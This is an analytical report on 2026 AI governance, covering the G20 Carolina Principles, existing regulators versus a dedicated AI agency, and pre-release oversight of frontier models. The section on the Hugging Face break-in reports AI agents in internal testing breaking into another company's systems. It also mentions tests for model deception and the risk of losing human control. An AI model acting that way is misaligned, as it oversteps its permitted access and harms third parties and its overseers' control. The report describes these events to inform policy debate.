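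Kratsios had predicted the opposite in January. He called the AI Act an "absolute disaster" and told NBC News that his fellow technology ministers were "all using our language". Each of them expected the other side to change its position, so both could accept a text that left the disagreement unresolved.

### China

China's science minister, Yin Hejun, and its vice minister of commerce attended the Chapel Hill meeting. Neither is known to have publicly explained why China agreed, and the best-known explanations come from commentators.

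One explanation, from the Taiwanese writer 陳榮祥, is that China already governs AI through existing departments. 陳榮祥 imagined a clause against new regulators, but the explanation is plausible without one. China's internet regulator has written rules specifically for generative AI since 2023, so China could accept a preference for existing regulators without giving up AI-specific rules. 陳榮祥 also suggested that signing spared Beijing from isolation and left the EU looking more alone, but that is a guess about motives, unsupported by any Chinese official.

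Nine days after the meeting, a harsher Chinese view of the Principles appeared in *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* ("The 'Carolina Principles' conceal selfish American calculations", 2026), a commentary from the newspaper Global Times on the state portal China.com.cn. The author, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argued that Washington wanted to lower costs for its technology companies at home and open markets for them abroad. In his account, the G20 was useful because, unlike the G7, it includes large emerging economies such as India and Brazil, whose reactions the United States could test.

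He supported the argument with a 2025 executive order that promotes the export of American AI technology, standards and governance models together. He also pointed out a tension in US policy between wanting fewer barriers to cross-border AI services and restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He warned that developing countries might find AI easier to adopt at first but later depend on foreign suppliers.

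The commentary is one scholar's opinion, and its appearance on a state portal does not make it government policy. It leaves out China's own agreement to the Principles. It mostly criticizes American motives and makes no real case against using existing regulators, so a government could share all the scholar's suspicions and still find clause III.1 harmless.

### Canada and the quieter members

Before the meeting, a Canadian government spokesperson told Rozen that the delegation would ask countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety". Canada was then in a trade war with the United States, so it had little reason to do the hosts a favour.

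The adopted texts contain similar language. The Principles call for building public trust, and the G20 ministers' Chapel Hill statement mentions "protecting our peoples from risks". Canada may have helped secure this language, but Kratsios had been making the argument about trust since at least the previous December, so the United States might have included it anyway.

Canada had also retreated from broad AI legislation before the Principles existed. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, planned to revive only the privacy part of Bill C-27, which would also have placed duties on "high-impact" AI systems. According to paNOW, a Canadian news site, he still wanted measures on deepfakes and the protection of children. This resembles the approach in clause III.2, which aims new rules at particular gaps.

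Japan's industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, said after the meeting that his country would work towards "growth and prosperity using AI", Jiji Press reported. South Korea's science minister talked about investment. These statements fit the parts of the Principles on research and adoption, but they don't show what either minister thinks of a separate AI regulator.

The British government published the Chapel Hill statement on its website, which confirms that it agreed but doesn't explain why. India was due to send a minister, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Washington to press G20 on light-touch AI regulation*, but neither India nor Brazil appears to have publicly explained its reasons. 陳榮祥 wrote that some representatives of emerging markets thought the text favoured countries already strong in chips and advanced models, but doesn't name them, so the claim is hard to check.

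### Was the text cheap to accept, or did members agree with it?

The text was non-binding and softly worded, and there is good evidence that this made it easy to accept. Kratsios presented its flexibility as an attraction, telling reporters that members could apply the Principles "within any legal system", according to IANS (2026). His remark implied that governments could sign without planning to change any laws.

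Members also got language they wanted. In the preamble, the G20 ministers upheld commitments to "fundamental freedoms", and clause III.9 supports building technological capabilities at home, which matters to countries worried about depending on foreign AI. In the companion AI Prosperity Objectives, the ministers acknowledged the G20's earlier AI principles and "human-centric" approaches, terms that European governments could readily support. Refusing to sign would have meant giving up these passages as well as the ones on regulation.

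The evidence that members had come to share the US view is more mixed. If they had, some would have turned away from broad AI laws or new AI agencies before Washington asked them to. Canada had turned away from broad AI legislation. Britain had decided in 2023, while Joe Biden was president, to rely on existing regulators, and India chose to rely mainly on existing law in its AI guidelines of November 2025. These governments probably agreed with much of clause III.1 on its merits.

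The EU is the clearest evidence against the idea that the other governments had generally changed their minds. It eased parts of its law but kept the AI Act and continued to enforce it during the meeting. Kratsios's remark that other ministers were using American language doesn't show whether they had changed their minds, since ministers may borrow phrases about innovation because they believe them or because the phrases commit them to very little.

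Pressure from the host may be another explanation. Lutnick acknowledged that politics had complicated the talks and complained of countries that stay out of a consensus "to make a point". Some delegations may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with Washington over a non-binding text, especially during trade disputes, but there is no public evidence that the United States threatened anyone or offered anything in return for a signature. China, at least, was willing to disagree with the hosts. It refused to accept parts of the G20 finance ministers' statement that same week, but seems to have found nothing in the Carolina Principles objectionable enough to refuse.

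## Do existing regulators handle AI better than a dedicated agency would?

The main British and American evaluations cannot settle this because they cover only existing regulators. None compares similar AI products under a sectoral regulator and under a dedicated AI authority to see which arrangement led to less harm, cost or delay. Dedicated authorities are also too new to have much of a record; Spain's dates only from 2023.

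In the evaluations, existing regulators handle AI fairly well when they can demand evidence from a system's developer and have staff who can judge it. Knowing their field has not been enough when they lacked either that power or that expertise. A new agency could provide both, but so could an amended statute or a bigger budget, depending on what is missing.

### Knowing the field and knowing the software

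In 2023, three years before the G20 ministers adopted clause III.1, Alex Engler made a fuller case for existing regulators in *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, a paper for the Washington think tank Brookings. He was writing about algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a flat or a university place. He thought it neither feasible nor desirable for one central body to set all the standards, because these algorithms differ so much in their data, purposes and risks. The Special Competitive Studies Project, another US think tank, also favoured existing regulators in *An American Approach to AI Governance*.

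In *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, the lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a single federal regulator for algorithms, but even the standards he suggested it might set drew on regulators that already knew about cars and jobs. A self-driving car would need fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, a figure from the road safety regulator's statistics. Hiring software could not underrepresent a protected group by more than 20 per cent, a threshold from federal employment guidelines.

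But a regulator can know its field well and still not understand the software. In *The case for a federal robotics commission* (Brookings, 2014), law professor Ryan Calo gave the example of Toyota drivers who complained that their cars accelerated by themselves. Congress wanted to know whether the electronics were at fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration lacked the expertise to find out, so it asked NASA, whose engineers cleared Toyota's electronics in February 2011. Calo argued that a road safety regulator can't call in NASA every time a car's software is in doubt.

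Calo proposed a Federal Robotics Commission that would have started with a handful of engineers and lawyers. They would have advised the transport, securities, medicines and aviation regulators and helped courts with technical cases. The commission would not have made or enforced rules, and Calo thought a full enforcement body "deeply inadvisable" at that stage. Tutt cited him as an ally, but the commission Calo described is closer to a testing institute or a coordinating body than to a dedicated AI authority. A government could set one up and still comply fully with clause III.1.

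### Powers that exist and powers that are missing

Existing regulators can also act at once, because most of the law they enforce applies regardless of the technology used. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, explains that American lending law applies whether a lender decides with pencil and paper or with an AI model. A new agency would first need a statute, a budget, staff and rules.

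But many of these powers predate AI and do not extend to it. Engler, who wanted to keep AI with existing agencies, wrote that many of those agencies could not make companies keep their data and code, could not demand to see either, and did not have the skill to audit a model if they obtained one. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, could not directly enforce discrimination law against a company that developed and sold a biased hiring tool.

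He proposed two new powers. Agencies could issue subpoenas for the data, code and documents behind an algorithm in their field, and could interview the people who built it. They could also write binding rules for a whole category of algorithms, such as those that sort job applications, if the category passed three tests:

- it could harm people's access to health care, economic opportunity or essential services
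- it affected a large number of people (Engler suggested perhaps 500,000) or more than a quarter of a particular group
- it influenced decisions that the agency already regulated

The rules could then require accuracy tests, disclosure to the people affected, or a human alternative. They would not cover most software, such as a program that recommends films.

Engler listed the weaknesses of his own scheme. An earlier GAO study of 16 federal rules had found that they took four years on average, and a hiring model might go through dozens of versions in that time. The scheme would not fund any experts. It would also be a major change, since Congress would have to give a dozen or more agencies new powers. The scheme would fit clause III.2, but it does not support a government that cites the Principles as a reason to do nothing.

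### One set of rules or two

Companies have an interest in dealing with one regulator. Engler added that people and algorithms usually make decisions together. For example, a model produces a credit score, and a loan officer decides what to do with it. If a banking regulator supervised the officer and an AI agency supervised the score, they would constantly argue over who was responsible for an unfair refusal. As lenders handed more of the decision to software, work would shift from the banking regulator to the AI agency, even though both would still be overseeing lending.

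The British government has made a similar argument. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, which Parallel Parliament (2026) republished, the minister Baroness Lloyd said that a single AI regulator for legal services would risk duplicating the work of existing regulators and creating uncertainty.

Tutt replied that agencies share responsibilities all the time. Under his plan, sectoral regulators could keep the main responsibility for their technologies while the central agency supplied expertise, and some rivalry might improve both. But elsewhere in the article he wanted the agency to have "ultimate authority" over the safety of algorithms in every kind of product, which is hard to reconcile with leaving sectoral regulators mainly responsible. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, has pointed out that Congress would have to define the boundary between the agencies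 in law and perhaps move projects out of existing ones. This would take a lot of work, but the institute did not treat it as a reason to abandon the idea.

The boundary is especially hard to draw because there is no agreed definition of AI. GAO auditors noted that some kinds of regression analysis, a statistical method lenders have used for decades, could arguably count. If they do, a dedicated AI agency would oversee a large share of ordinary banking. If they do not, a lender could perhaps avoid the agency by choosing an older method that treats applicants just as badly. A banking regulator does not need to settle the definition, because it supervises the loan either way. This is one of the better arguments for existing regulators, and it gets less attention than the argument about expertise.

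### The case for a single agency

Tutt's main argument was that few people understand the most complex algorithms well enough to judge their dangers, and industry pays those people well. He argued that one agency could gather more of that talent than ten agencies could, and that its staff would learn from every case. If the same algorithm one day drove a car and flew an aeroplane, two regulators might treat it differently, and neither would learn what the other had found.

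Some of that difference would be justified. Software in a cockpit needs a lower error rate than software that recommends films, and even two safety regulators may have good reasons to set different limits. Inconsistency is a problem when two regulators reach different answers to the same technical question, such as whether a developer tested its software on representative data. That is a reason for regulators to share testing, but not necessarily a reason to move enforcement to a dedicated agency.

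Tutt would have let the agency block the most dangerous algorithms until it had approved them, and leave most others alone. He sketched a scale of five types to separate them, from software that follows fixed instructions to software that can improve itself without limit. The second-highest type was software that could pass for a human in conversation, which he equated with human intelligence. Ordinary chatbots can now do this, so a scale adopted in 2017 would already have needed revision. Tutt left such classifications to the agency, which could have revised them faster than a legislature could have amended a law.

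In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems*, the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a new agency that could certify AI systems as safe but had no power to ban anything. Developers could submit their source code and test results for certification. This would be voluntary, but it would affect how courts handled lawsuits over the system.

If the agency had certified a tool that reads chest X-rays and the tool missed a patient's tumour, the patient would have to prove that someone had been negligent in designing, making or operating the tool. If the maker had skipped certification, she would only have to prove that the tool had caused her harm, and she could recover the full amount from any company in the chain, including the distributor. A cautious company would seek certification to limit its liability, while one that was sure of its product could go without and accept the risk.

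Scherer and Tutt disagreed about how much courts can do. Scherer's incentive works only if victims sue, and to sue they have to know that an algorithm harmed them. The patient with the missed tumour will probably find out, but someone denied a loan by a faulty model probably won't. Tutt wanted approval before release because he thought harms would often be too hard to trace to an algorithm and courts would respond too slowly. For harms that people don't notice, Tutt's argument seems stronger than Scherer's.

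A law article whose abstract appeared on the blog barnoldlaw (2020) argued that AI is so fast, complex and unpredictable that sectoral regulation reaches its limits, and that a new "FDA for algorithms" would also be of limited use. The article partly blamed the incentives of AI developers, which reorganising government would not change.

### Capture by industry

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the industry it oversees. This could happen quickly to an AI agency, because the same few companies would be its main source of information and recruits and the main employers of its former staff. AI Now Institute's *Why an independent agency and why the FDA* warned that an agency modelled on the FDA could end up handing out "check-box certification". Companies could then point to a government stamp, and regulators might neglect their existing enforcement powers.

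Some of the largest companies have asked for a dedicated AI agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the US Senate in May 2023 that a new body should license the most capable AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft supported the idea a few days later, according to Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*. A licence costs a small company proportionately more than a large one, so the request is consistent with self-interest, though it may also have been sincere.

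Existing regulators have had longer to grow close to their industries. Tutt relied on an earlier argument by Oren Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren about consumer credit. They held that US bank regulators had the authority to protect borrowers but little motivation, because their main job was to keep banks profitable, while the Federal Trade Commission was motivated but lacked the authority. After the financial crisis, Congress responded by creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tutt thought was "remarkably nimble, powerful, scalable, and effective" and a good model for an AI agency.

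The CFPB's history since then shows a risk that an AI agency with a similar design would share. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss the CFPB's director at will. In February 2025 Russell Vought, who had signed the White House guidance on AI in 2020, became the agency's acting director and told staff to stop nearly all their work, which led to a long court fight. Putting consumer protection in one agency made it stronger under leaders who wanted to use it, but also made it easier for other leaders to stop.

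Both arrangements are vulnerable to capture. Tutt quoted the legal scholar Rachel Barkow's observation that two agencies are harder to capture than one. This suggests some overlap may be justified despite its drawbacks. For example, a testing institute could publish findings that a sectoral regulator would rather ignore.

### Britain since 2023

Britain has tried the sectoral approach most deliberately. In a March 2023 white paper, the government asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency, to AI in their own fields. It did not create a dedicated AI regulator or give existing regulators any new legal duty. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 regulators with responsibilities for AI.

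The government gave the regulators £10 million to prepare. Split evenly among 13 bodies, that would be about £770,000 each, enough for a small team of specialists for a year or two. In 2024 the House of Commons science committee called the sum "clearly insufficient", though it broadly endorsed leaving AI to sectoral regulators, Tech Monitor reported. The government replied that it was improving regulators' skills as part of a wider £100 million package, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman*. The committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if the sectoral approach fell short.

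By February 2026 the regulators had become very unequal in resources. Three of them gave evidence that month to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in a hearing published as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Ofcom, the communications regulator, had around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law across the whole economy, had an annual budget of £17.1 million for all its work. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said the figure had not changed since 2012 and amounted to a 35 per cent cut over the past decade.

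This is good evidence for Tutt's point about scarce talent. Discrimination is among the most common worries about AI in hiring and lending, and the body responsible for tackling it is one of the least able to hire engineers. But ministers could presumably address this without a central agency, either by paying for a pool of specialists to work with the smaller regulators or by raising the commission's budget. The UK AI Security Institute already pools experts for the British government, and had tested more than 30 models by June, according to Baroness Lloyd. Stephenson wanted the government to fund existing regulators properly before doing anything else.

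The hearing also revealed gaps in the law. None of the three regulators could stop a new AI product from entering the market. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that AI chatbots and image generators involved new activities that did not fall clearly within its online safety powers. Stephenson cited the tax authority's use of travel data to find people who had moved abroad but were still claiming child benefit. In 63 per cent of the cases, she said, the person had not left for good. Some had flown out and come home across the Irish land border, where no one recorded their return. The data was as much at fault as the software, but she thought social security was less well regulated than health care and might need extra oversight.

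The regulators generally did not ask for a new agency. William Malcolm of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said the office had enough power to step in when companies got the basics wrong, and would soon be able to demand technical reports and compel witnesses. Breeze said that if the government set up a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. This testimony calls for some caution, because officials rarely tell Parliament that another body should do their job. Their complaints about money call for the same caution, although the commission's frozen budget gave the committee some evidence for them.

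Finance is an example of the sectoral approach with a well-resourced regulator. The House of Commons Treasury Committee found in January 2026 that about 75 per cent of British financial firms use AI. It accused the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) of a "wait-and-see approach" (Sagar, *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks*, 2026). The FCA and the Bank's supervisory arm had told the committee that the existing framework protected consumers and financial stability well enough (Regulation Tomorrow, *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services*, 2026). All three bodies rejected the criticism in April (FIN, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026).

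Even so, the committee did not ask for a separate set of rules for AI, as the law firm HFW noted in *AI in financial services*. It wanted the existing bodies to do more. Another law firm summarised its requests in Linklaters' *FCA set deadline for giving UK firms more AI guidance*:

- practical guidance from the FCA by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI
- stress tests that simulate a market shock driven by AI
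- direct supervision of major AI and cloud companies, by designating them as critical suppliers to the financial system

The last request matters most here, because it would extend financial supervision to the companies that supply the technology.

The human rights committee went much further in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discussed the difficulty of tracing a harm to its cause and the limits of what regulators can do. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement" in UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The committee made 20 recommendations, including duties on AI developers as well as on the organisations that use their products, and ministers had two months to respond (Rijo, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers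 on AI law*, 2026).

The two committees probably reached different conclusions because they looked at different regulators. Banks and insurers already answer to well-staffed bodies that can inspect them, so the Treasury Committee could reasonably tell those bodies to work harder. The human rights committee looked at harms that occur in every sector, and the main regulator for those harms had neither the money nor the power to stop a product in advance. Neither committee measured how much harm AI had caused, so their reports are better evidence about the regulators' capacity than about their results.

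In 2026 ministers were still committed to regulating most AI at the point of use. In January they wrote to 19 regulators asking for plans to enable safe innovation with AI. In the June debate Lord Harper, a Conservative who also opposed a single AI regulator, asked why they had dropped an earlier commitment to legislate across sectors. Baroness Lloyd answered that regulators understand their sectors, the specific uses of AI in them and the risks to consumers. Clause III.1, which the ministers adopted in Chapel Hill three months later, makes the same argument.

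### American medical devices

The FDA has the longest record with AI of any major sectoral regulator. By January 2025 it had authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of them for reading scans. It already had most of what advocates of a dedicated agency want, including technical staff and the power to keep a product off the market. Engler left medical devices out of his scheme for that reason, and Tutt took the FDA as his model. Both treated it as a regulator that works, though they disagreed about whether to copy it for AI in general.

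The number of authorisations shows that an existing regulator can handle AI in volume, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the devices work. Most reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. In a 2021 *Nature Medicine* paper, Eric Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries of 130 AI devices. For 126, the makers had relied only on retrospective studies, which test a device on data from past patients. For 93, the summary reported no test at more than one site. A tool that reads scans well in the hospital where its maker trained it may do worse in another with different machines and patients.

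Regulators can also miss what is new about a device when they judge it by its likeness to an old one. Calo described criticism that the FDA had approved surgical robots too quickly because it compared them to keyhole surgery. The robots sometimes glitched, and surgeons had to take over by hand while the patient stayed under anaesthetic for longer.

The FDA has adapted since then. AI developers often want to update their models after sale, which used to require a new application for each significant change. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a plan for future changes in advance, so a maker can retrain its model within agreed limits. Clauses III.3 and III.5 recommend this approach, and Congress only had to amend the law of an existing regulator. The FDA could also fix the weak evidence behind many devices by asking for better studies. A separate AI agency might have insisted on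 them sooner, but it would still have needed doctors to judge which errors matter.

### American finance

GAO reviewed seven federal financial regulators. Officials at most of them believed their existing powers were generally sufficient to supervise AI, and they had made modest use of those powers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, had sent banks 17 formal demands to correct AI-related problems since fiscal year 2020. The CFPB had taken six enforcement actions since 2020, including one against a large bank whose automated fraud detection had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had brought at least eight cases in 2023 and 2024, including some against companies that had falsely claimed to use AI.

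These cases support the view that existing law can apply to AI. Fraud law covers lies about AI, and the legal limits on freezing a bank account apply whether a clerk or a program does it. It is harder to judge success from the number of cases, because no one knows how many violations there were. Twenty cases would be an impressive total if there were 25 violations but a poor one if there were 2,000.

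Inspections by existing regulators have found weaknesses in how financial firms manage AI. When the SEC examined about 30 investment advisers in 2023, most did not have comprehensive policies on their use of AI, and several had misrepresented how they used it. The OCC reviewed seven large banks between 2019 and 2023 and thought many of them managed their models satisfactorily. But some had classed AI models as low risk, which can mean less frequent checks, and all seven gave only limited information on how they tested for bias. The regulators deserve credit for finding these problems, but the OCC's review took four years and covered only seven banks.

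Some companies told the auditors that they held back from using AI because they were unsure how the rules applied to it. Existing law gives companies the clarity promised in clause III.3 only if regulators explain how the old rules apply to new products.

### One credit score, two lenders

The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA), which supervises non-profit lenders owned by their members, was the exception among the regulators. Its officials told the auditors that they did not have enough power.

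Suppose a software firm sells the same credit-scoring model to a national bank and a credit union. The model treats any gap in employment as a strong warning sign, so it turns down many women who have just returned from maternity leave and would have repaid their loans.

| Lender | Who can examine the lender | Who can examine the software firm |
|---|---|---|
| National bank | The OCC, and the CFPB on consumer law if the bank has more than $10 billion in assets | The OCC, for services the firm performs for the bank |
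| State bank outside the Federal Reserve System | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, with the same role for the CFPB | The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, on the same terms |
| Finance company that is not a bank | The CFPB, if the company is of a type it supervises | The CFPB, as the lender's service provider |
| Federal credit union | The NCUA, with the same role for the CFPB at the largest | Not the NCUA |

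OCC examiners can ask the bank how it tested the model and whether anyone independent checked the results. If the bank says the software firm would not tell it, the OCC can examine the firm's services as if the bank performed them on its own premises. This works best when the firm scores applicants for the bank. It is less clear whether the power covers software the bank buys and runs on its own computers. If the examiners find the fault, they can order the bank to correct it.

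An examiner at the credit union can ask the same questions but will probably learn less. The NCUA and the industry told GAO that credit unions typically cannot afford to build AI systems themselves. They therefore depend on what the seller tells them. Many smaller banks also rely on outside vendors, Michael Clements, the GAO director responsible for the report, said, according to MeriTalk. But those banks' regulators can examine the vendors, which the NCUA cannot do. It can press the credit union to stop using the model, which is a drastic remedy when the model may need only one correction. Its guidance on checking models is little help because it dates from 2016 and covers only models that forecast interest-rate risk.

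Other bodies fill part of this gap. The CFPB has some authority over firms that serve large numbers of small lenders, though only under consumer law and only if its leaders choose to use it. The Federal Trade Commission can investigate the software firm for deceptive or unfair practices, but does not routinely inspect it. Discrimination law also does little to reach the seller, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to lenders and, according to Engler, technically does not cover sellers of algorithmic credit scores. A regulator that finds the fault therefore has to correct it lender by lender.

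That leaves at least three things that nobody can properly check. No federal regulator can routinely examine the firm to see whether its work puts credit unions at financial risk. No regulator is responsible for following the model across sectors either, so if the firm also sells its score to landlords and employers, women with employment gaps may lose flats and jobs for the same reason without any regulator noticing. And if the model is too complex to explain, the examiners may never learn why it refused a particular applicant. They could send it pairs of applications that differ only in the employment gap and compare the scores, but this would show only whether the gap changes the score, not why.

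A dedicated AI authority would help most with following the model across sectors. It could examine the software firm once, on behalf of every customer, and tell the housing and employment regulators what it had found. It might also have better engineers to test an opaque model, but it could not make the model explainable.

Congress could close the credit union gap without a new agency by giving the NCUA the power over vendors that bank regulators already have, a clear application of clause III.2. The NCUA held that power temporarily around 2000, when regulators feared that the date change would make computers fail, and lost it at the end of 2001. GAO recommended in 2015 that Congress consider restoring it, and CU Times' *NCUA details its AI programs, asks Congress for third-party vendor authority* (2022) reported that an NCUA official asked for it again at a 2022 hearing on AI. Congress had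 still not acted by February 2025. The NCUA has also been slow to act where it doesn't need Congress. In March 2026, it told GAO that it had put up a web page of AI resources. GAO replied that this was not the detailed guidance on models it had recommended, and left the recommendation open.

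## Who oversees general-purpose AI models, which belong to no single sector?

Most countries have no regulator whose job is to check a general-purpose model before its public release. Medical, banking and aviation regulators each see what such a model does in their own field, but none is responsible for the model itself. In the United States, this job was taken on in 2026 by whichever officials could find a legal power to use. By early December the administration had a process for reviewing the most capable models before release, but it had not published the framework for those reviews. It had not created a new regulator, though it had not clearly given up the idea.

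### Dangers that come before any use

Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding unknown flaws in software. A hospital uses it to draft letters to patients, and a bank uses it to answer customers' questions. The medical and banking regulators could examine both uses thoroughly and find nothing wrong, while a criminal used the model to break into the hospital's computers. The model could already find such flaws when its training ended, and at that point only the developer could measure or limit that ability.

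Biological weapons raise the same problem. American laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens have to register with the federal government, which inspects them. Because these rules apply to laboratories, they give inspectors no reason to visit the developer of an AI model that could help someone make such a pathogen.

Regulators who oversee particular uses of AI may also act too late. The FDA can order the recall of a faulty X-ray tool, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

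Clause III.1 covers only the "use" of technologies, so it does not apply to this stage. The summary in the Chapel Hill statement, which the U.S. Department of Commerce published, is also limited to use.

### Who was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in?

An AI model can cause harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, during internal testing at OpenAI, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. KQED reported that OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including one it had not yet released. No hospital or bank was using the agents, so no sectoral regulator was obviously in charge.

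*Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries that followed from a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", according to *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). The FTC's investigation is wider, covering possible dangers to consumers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, according to *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026).

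None of these bodies routinely supervises how companies test their models. The subcommittee can hold hearings but cannot fine anyone. The FTC and the attorneys general can sue companies, mostly under consumer protection and data breach laws that legislators wrote for other problems.

It was unclear whether the incident even had to be reported. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. LawAI, a legal research group, thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois.

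OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under the AI Act. But LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that the EU's reporting duty has important limits and that similar incidents could go unreported.

### Is this a gap in the sense of clause III.2?

Clause III.2 would direct new rules at matters that existing law "cannot adequately address". Someone who thinks existing law can adequately address general-purpose models can point first to criminal law. Breaking into a computer and committing fraud are already crimes, whatever software the culprit uses. Nguyen and colleagues wanted investigators to treat the Hugging Face break-in as a conventional failure of safeguards. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents helps the company by making the question of who is liable look newer and harder than it is.

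Dividing the dangers among existing agencies may also be easier than it looks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposed a network of small private evaluators, each answering to an agency that already has expertise in the subject. Those testing for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and those testing for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. This proposal would extend the reasoning of clause III.1 to models that belong to no sector.

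The argument that existing law leaves a gap depends on the word "adequately". A court can make a company pay for a data breach, but no court could compensate for the harm from an engineered pandemic. Computer crime law also generally requires intent, and it is unclear whose intent counts when an AI agent picks a target that no employee chose. Governments need a way to act before such harms occur, and most countries have no law that provides one.

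Cato also concedes part of the point. Its article describes existing institutions as "poorly equipped to evaluate" the risks of frontier models, and the evaluators it proposes would need a charter from Congress. Under the proposal, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) alone would decide which models are capable enough to count as frontier models and what minimum tests they must all pass. Responsibility for the loss of human control over a model is even harder to assign, because no existing agency covers it.

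Existing law probably leaves a narrow gap. It deals with much of the harm that people do with general-purpose models, but it is much weaker on the testing and security of a few very capable models before release, including while their developers experiment with them. In June 2026, the US government wanted to stop a model and had no law designed for the purpose, which is good evidence of this gap.

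### A voluntary order and a compulsory letter

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose advanced hacking skills alarmed officials and banks. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on 21 May, but put it off because he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly did so after calls from David Sacks and other technology figures (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on 2 June.

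Under that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. It gave all the work to existing bodies, including the Treasury and CISA, an approach US officials recommended to the G20 three months later. The designation depends only on cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model whose only dangerous abilities were in biology.

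Just Security pointed out that a compulsory version would have needed a basis in an existing statute or a new law from Congress. Ten days later the Commerce Department claimed to have such a basis. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, who would later host the Chapel Hill meeting, signed a letter requiring Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

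The letter stretched export law in several ways, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026):

- The department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.
- It counted remote access as an export, although its own advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using cloud software from abroad is not one. A bill in Congress would grant the power over remote access that the department assumed it already had.
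- It relied on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner in the world.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "trusted partners" to use Mythos again. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group, at the government's request. DW reported that the department lifted the controls on Anthropic after about two and a half weeks, once the company had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively.

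Critics on both the left and the right said this amounted to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, described a "de facto involuntary" system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepted that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. It objected to unpublished rules, which would let an administration give early access to its own party and refuse it to the other.

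Existing law stopped the models quickly. But Anthropic had no published threshold to stay under, no test to pass, and no deadline for the government's decision. A government could fairly call that inadequate in the sense of clause III.2.

### The proposal for an AI version of FINRA

By mid-July the heads of three leading developers had each called for a body to oversee frontier models. In June, according to SiliconANGLE, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had suggested that it could supervise them the way the Federal Aviation Administration supervises aviation. On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed a standards body like FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI preferred an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

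Under Hassabis's plan, the body would set benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models up to 30 days before release for tests of cyber and biological dangers and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market, wherever they were developed. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said he wanted the body running before the end of the year and called the crackdown on Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call".

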